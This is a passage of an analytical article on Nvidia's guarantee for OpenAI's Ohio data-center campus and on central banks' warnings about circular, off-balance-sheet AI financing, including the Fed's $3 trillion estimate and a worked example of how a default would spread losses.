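Kress also offered evidence about the customers of Nvidia's customers, saying that nearly 20 AI startups each had annualized revenue of more than $1 billion, up from 13 two quarters earlier. This differs from the telecom boom. In December 1999, more than a year after Lucent had offered it $2 billion, Winstar reported annualized revenue of only a little over $300 million, according to a Wired article that Zitron quotes. But adding up AI companies' revenue can count the same money more than once. Together AI, one of the companies Kress named, rents computing to other AI businesses, so part of its revenue comes from their spending.

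Venture capital is a less reliable sign of demand. Kress said investors had put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that such companies spend roughly 70% of it on computing. That would be about $280 billion for buying and renting chips. The investment shows that investors expect AI to earn a lot, but not that users already pay enough to cover its costs. If the total includes the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February, more than a quarter of the total went to one company, and Nvidia provided $30 billion of that company's share.

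OpenAI is still unprofitable. Its $122 billion funding round would cover about 16% of the $750 billion it reportedly expected to spend on computing through 2030. According to Hong, Nvidia told investors that each gigawatt would cost $50–60 billion in total and that OpenAI would have to reinvest future revenue to pay for its expansion. Chip purchases for the later Ohio phases therefore depend heavily on money that OpenAI has not yet earned or raised.

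### How much of Nvidia's business rests on its own support

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much Nvidia's financing has added to its chip sales, but the available numbers give a rough idea. Nvidia's largest direct payment to a customer in 2026 was its $30 billion investment in OpenAI. If OpenAI had spent all of it on Nvidia hardware by the end of October, that would have been about 10% of Nvidia's revenue for the three quarters ending then. The extra sales were probably much smaller, because chips were scarce and other customers would have bought many of them. They could have been larger if Nvidia's investment persuaded other investors and lenders to give OpenAI money that it also spent on chips.

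The major AI labs' share of Nvidia's sales is likely to grow. Kress expects them to provide about 15% of data-center revenue in 2026 and about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year, when Nvidia forecasts that its total sales will rise by 70%. For every $100 of total sales this fiscal year, about $14 would come from the labs. Next year, that $100 would grow to $170, with about $42 from the labs. If both estimates cover the same companies, the labs would account for roughly $28 of the $70 increase, or 40% of Nvidia's growth.

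Not all of that depends on Nvidia's support, since the labs also have revenue and other investors. But the estimate leaves out neoclouds that borrow against Nvidia's promises. Sales to customers that need Nvidia's help are still a minority of its business, but they could soon provide a large part of its growth. Nvidia expects its chip shortage to ease at about the same time, and fewer other buyers may then be waiting to replace these customers.

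## What the deal adds to fears of an AI bubble

AI is a bubble if share prices or investment are higher than the income from AI will ever justify. Investors can test this only after several years of results. A fall in share prices would not prove it, since prices can recover, and neither would the failure of one company.

The Ohio campus illustrates how much income the spending requires. OpenAI's rent for the phases Nvidia supports is roughly $10 billion a year, and the first set of chips would cost about $170 billion at the prices Nvidia expects for Vera Rubin. If the chips last five years and investors want a 10% return, the chips must earn about $45 billion a year. To cover the rent as well, the site would need to bring in about $55 billion a year after running costs, or about $45 billion if the chips last seven years. The investment was a bubble if AI companies fall far short of such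 figures at most of their sites, but not if they reach them, even if shares crash along the way.

Until then, people can only judge whether the forecasts are plausible. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found mixed evidence in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026, according to *美联储重磅报告* (2026) on Yicai, a Chinese business news site. Share prices were high relative to companies' current earnings, and the extra return investors could expect from shares over bonds was near the low end of its historical range. But prices had fallen relative to forecast earnings over the past year, because the forecasts had risen. Whether shares are too expensive therefore depends heavily on those forecasts, which the European Central Bank considers "very ambitious" for AI companies.

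The Ohio guarantee makes the forecasts harder to check. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the ECB warns that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". SB Energy's lenders can rely partly on Nvidia, so their willingness to lend is weak evidence that they expect OpenAI to earn $55 billion a year from the site. The guarantee does not change what people will pay for AI, and if they pay too little, it will have helped to build a campus that lenders might otherwise have refused to finance.

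A crash would not necessarily spread through the financial system. When technology shares collapsed between 2000 and 2002, shareholders bore most of the losses and few banks failed. The mortgage losses of 2007 and 2008 did far more damage because they hit banks and insurers that had borrowed heavily. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* similarly distinguishes short-term distortions in prices from longer-term financial risks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that the ECB sees parallels with both episodes because AI companies have taken on debt so quickly. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* estimates that data centers could need investment equal to 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, with a growing share coming from debt structures that mask the risk.

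### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

The Fed's November report has a section on borrowing for data centers, which none of the previous five editions had, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of the investment-grade bonds issued by non-financial companies, up from less than 6%.

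The report also describes "circular financing". According to Yicai, chip makers help smaller companies buy GPUs by guaranteeing the resale value of the GPUs those companies pledge as loan collateral. Often, chip makers and hyperscalers also buy shares in the same companies. The Fed concludes that the large companies could lose much more in a downturn than their reported debts suggest. The Ohio deal fits this description, except that Nvidia is guaranteeing buildings and power instead of chips.

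The Fed looked at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Together they had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. They had made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, which include residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. Fed Governor Michael Barr (2026), in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech he gave in Milan on 16 November, called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value". By comparison, he expected the seven companies' reported debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. (EconoTimes writes that it had already done so by June.)

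The Fed warns that these commitments are "not directly comparable" with debt. One reason is that the Fed adds up future payments at face value. A lease costing $1 billion a year for 15 years counts as $15 billion, but at a 6% discount rate it is worth about $9.7 billion today. The companies will also get something for most of this money, such as a building to use or memory chips to put into computers they can sell. Guarantees may never cost anything. Some of the commitments probably overlap, because the memory Nvidia has ordered goes into machines that cloud companies have promised to buy.

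In the newsletter article *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) recalculated the total from the seven companies' own filings for dates around 30 June. It found $1.14 trillion of leases, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and only $115 billion of guarantees, about 4% of the total. These add up to $3.18 trillion, slightly more than the firm's reading of the Fed's chart.

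Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee seven weeks after that date. Its $105 billion cap nearly doubles the seven companies' guarantees, to $220 billion, but adds only about 3% to the overall total. For anyone worried about the full $3 trillion, ordinary leases and orders matter more. Microsoft alone had $329 billion of leases yet to start, and Alphabet had $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content.

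The $3 trillion also excludes OpenAI's rent, SB Energy's construction costs and the power plants in Ohio, because these belong to companies or governments outside the Fed's seven. Funding for the plants may be less settled than officials suggested in March. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SB Energy says it has signed no agreement with any government body, binding or otherwise, on how to pay for them.

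### Guarantees by Google, Broadcom and Meta

Companies besides Nvidia are lending their credit to the AI industry. The amounts in the table come from Cape Fear Advisors' article, with the cap on the Ohio guarantee added to Nvidia's figure.

| Company | Maximum under guarantees | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, including Ohio | $108.5 billion | 49% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 23% |
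| Broadcom | $29 billion | 13% |
| Meta | $28 billion | 13% |
| Oracle | $3.3 billion | 1% |

Alphabet's support is the closest to Nvidia's. About $43.8 billion of it is what Alphabet calls "credit backstops" for data-center variable interest entities (VIEs), which are separate legal entities in which a company can carry much of the risk through contracts without owning most of the shares. One of the projects is in Kentucky, where Google guaranteed data-center leases for Anthropic, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*. Brinsa argues that such guarantees can also secure rights to the computing capacity. Google both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, as Nvidia does with OpenAI. But Google could handle a default more easily than Nvidia because its cloud business could use an empty data center.

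Broadcom also supplies Anthropic, which was using $35 billion of outside financing to add computing capacity that runs on Broadcom's chips. Some of Broadcom's $29 billion of guarantees may support that financing, but the newsletter does not name the beneficiaries or give the terms. If the guarantees cover chips, they could be riskier per dollar than Nvidia's, because chips lose value faster than land and power connections.

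Meta's $28 billion guarantee protects lenders if Meta itself leaves the data center it rents in Louisiana, whereas Nvidia's protects them if OpenAI runs out of money. Meta has promised that the buildings will be worth a minimum amount when it leaves. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) explains that AI hardware is useful for only four to six years, so companies prefer short leases, and lenders then want protection in case the tenant does not renew. Meta considers a payment improbable and has recorded no liability.

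These other guarantees make the Ohio deal look less unusual in form, but they also make it riskier, because a slump in demand for computing could trigger several of them at once. The guarantors would then all be looking for new tenants or buyers.

### Warnings from other official bodies

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, wrote about this kind of financing in March 2026, before anyone had reported the Ohio talks. Its paper *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a common arrangement in which a separate company borrows to build a data center. A hyperscaler usually owns a minority of that company, signs a long lease and may add a guarantee. Private credit funds and other institutions hold the debt, most of which stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing". The concern is hidden debt, which can exist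 even if no money returns to the company that gave the support.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had warned specifically about circular financing among AI companies by the end of May, according to Shaping Tomorrow. In an interview published on 26 November, the IMF's Tobias Adrian listed AI among the threats to financial stability, along with government finances, borrowing and geopolitics (Jeffery, 2026, *The IMF’s Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks*).

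The Bank of England also published a financial stability report on 26 November. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The bank estimated the largest cloud companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion and was careful to explain that this is not a forecast of losses. The ECB also has a figure above $4 trillion, but the two measure different things:

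| Institution | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | over $3 trillion | Off-balance-sheet commitments of seven companies, including Nvidia |
| ECB | over $4 trillion | Off-balance-sheet AI commitments of big technology companies |
| Bank of England | just over $4 trillion | Debt and off-balance-sheet commitments of six companies, not including Nvidia |

The Fed's $3 trillion plus the $800 billion of reported debt comes close to the Bank of England's figure, even though the lists of companies differ. This agreement gives some reassurance that the arithmetic is right, but it adds less to the case for worrying, because the central banks are mostly reading the same companies' filings.

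None of these official warnings appears to name the Ohio deal. The BIS article and the IMF's warning about circular financing came before the July story, and the Bank of England's total leaves out Nvidia. Cape Fear Advisors examined the Fed's wording phrase by phrase and found no indication of whether the Fed had counted the guarantee. The officials were describing an industry-wide practice, but their concerns apply to the deal.

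### What 23 people can show

The Fed's report includes a survey from September and October in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms about the main threats to financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty of them (87%) mentioned AI, up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the spring survey.

With so few people, each answer moves the autumn result by more than four percentage points, but the increase is still probably more than chance. If opinion had not changed and the New York Fed had picked its contacts at random, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. The contacts are not a random sample, though. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* says in its spring edition that staff ask for these views as part of gathering market intelligence. The results therefore show that well-informed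 people in regular contact with the Fed had become more worried, but not what share of the financial industry agrees.

The 87% also combines different worries. Respondents mentioned cyberattacks, complex AI financing and weak AI earnings pulling down the stock market, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Someone who feared only AI-assisted hacking would count toward the total, so it overstates concern about deals like the one in Ohio. The 52% (12 people) who named a broad fall in the prices of risky assets may be a better measure of concern about a crash. Respondents did not estimate how likely any of these events is, and the Fed says that the answers do not represent its views.

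### How a loss in Ohio would travel

If OpenAI stopped paying its rent, SB Energy would be the first to lose income. It would then struggle to pay its lenders, who would seek the guaranteed part of the shortfall from Nvidia.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a finished building cost $20 billion. SB Energy put in $4 billion, private credit funds lent $4 billion at a high interest rate, and insurers and banks lent the other $12 billion with first claim on the property. Then OpenAI fails, and the building sells for $9 billion. Nvidia has guaranteed a minimum value of $15 billion, so it pays the $6 billion difference, which goes to the lenders.

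| Who loses | Without the guarantee | With the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Private credit funds | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Insurers and banks | $3 billion | nothing |
| Nvidia | nothing | $6 billion |
| **Total** | **$11 billion** | **$11 billion** |

The guarantee shifts more than half of the loss to Nvidia's shareholders. Nvidia's bonds might fall in price, but their owners would still receive every payment unless Nvidia came close to default. For this building, the guarantee makes the financial system safer, because Nvidia can bear a loss more easily than a fund or insurer that has borrowed heavily. This assumes that SB Energy would have built it without the guarantee. If lenders would have refused to finance it, the $11 billion loss could not have occurred, because the building would not exist.

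SB Energy's lenders have less protection against an early failure, because Nvidia's main shortfall payment applies only once a building is ready. A failure in 2027 would leave the lenders with most of the risk on unfinished sites.

OpenAI's failure would also affect landlords and cloud companies that have no guarantee from Nvidia. Oracle is the most obvious example because it depends heavily on OpenAI and has the lowest investment-grade rating from S&P. One more downgrade would force some bond funds to sell Oracle's bonds because they can hold only investment-grade debt. Those sales would lower prices for investors who had never lent to a data center in Ohio.

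The riskier debt from data-center projects belongs mainly to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Business development companies are American investment funds that lend mostly to small and medium-sized businesses. A life insurer can often wait for prices to recover after losses because it owes most of its money to policyholders over many years, although large life insurers were already using a lot of borrowed money. A credit fund may have less time if its investors ask for their money back. According to Yicai's account of the Fed report, prices for business development companies were falling and some funds were still limiting withdrawals, so part of this market was under strain before any large AI borrower had failed.

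Banks are involved because they lend to these funds as well as to AI companies. Shaping Tomorrow cites the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, as estimating that banks have extended around $220 billion in credit lines to private credit. It also cites commercial estimates of up to $500 billion. The Fed puts the largest US banks' total exposure at close to $1 trillion. That figure includes loans, many of them very safe, to the biggest technology companies and to utilities, as well as loans to developers and private credit funds. If borrowers behind a tenth of the total defaulted and the banks recovered 40% of what they were owed, the banks would lose about $60 billion. The six largest US banks earned more than twice that in 2024, so the loss would hurt but probably not threaten them.

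### How much the largest companies could absorb

The Fed writes that the largest technology companies "may absorb losses" in a downturn, and that they could have far more at stake than their reported liabilities suggest. Their ability to absorb losses benefits lenders, because companies such as Microsoft and Google have large profits from businesses other than AI. Shareholders in those companies have more reason to worry about the exposure beyond reported liabilities.

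Barr was fairly calm about direct losses. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that he argued the debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital, the shareholder money that covers losses before depositors or lenders are affected. He also said that the big cloud companies had not yet spent or borrowed as much in total as telecom companies did in the investment cycle that began in 1995. Strong cash flow had kept the cloud companies' borrowing low until 2026, but they were quickly catching up with the telecom totals.

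Barr was more concerned about smaller companies that rely on their suppliers. Large cloud companies and chip designers have put more than $100 billion into AI developers and cloud startups, which use the money to buy or rent computing from those same investors. Nvidia's nearly $50 billion of investments in AI labs would account for up to half of that. Barr considers these sums small for the suppliers but essential to the companies that receive them, which will eventually need paying customers to replace the money. OpenAI fits this description, since Nvidia could absorb the loss of its $30 billion stake while OpenAI still has to find the income to pay its rent.

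Barr also warned that complex financing "can exacerbate selloffs" because investors cannot easily tell who bears the risk. In a sudden fall, they may sell the shares and bonds of every company that might be exposed. The Fed found that hedge funds' use of borrowed money was at its highest since its data began in 2013, and that a few funds accounted for much of it. If prices dropped, those funds might have to sell quickly to repay their lenders, which would push prices down further.

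The Ohio guarantee is easier to assess than many other commitments because Nvidia has published the cap and main terms. But investors can't see the schedule of guaranteed values or the payment formula, which would matter most in a panic. Nvidia's shareholders would then have to guess how much it would pay, even if lenders in Ohio knew that it would pay them.

There seems to be no official estimate of the total damage. Fed Chair Kevin Warsh said on the day of Barr's speech that staff had begun modeling scenarios ranging from an AI-driven boom to an AI disappointment. Large companies can absorb losses, but this may protect lenders better than it protects the economy. A company that has to pay for its partners' failures is likely to spend less on new data centers, and Barr warned that disappointing returns could slow growth by reducing business investment and consumer spending.
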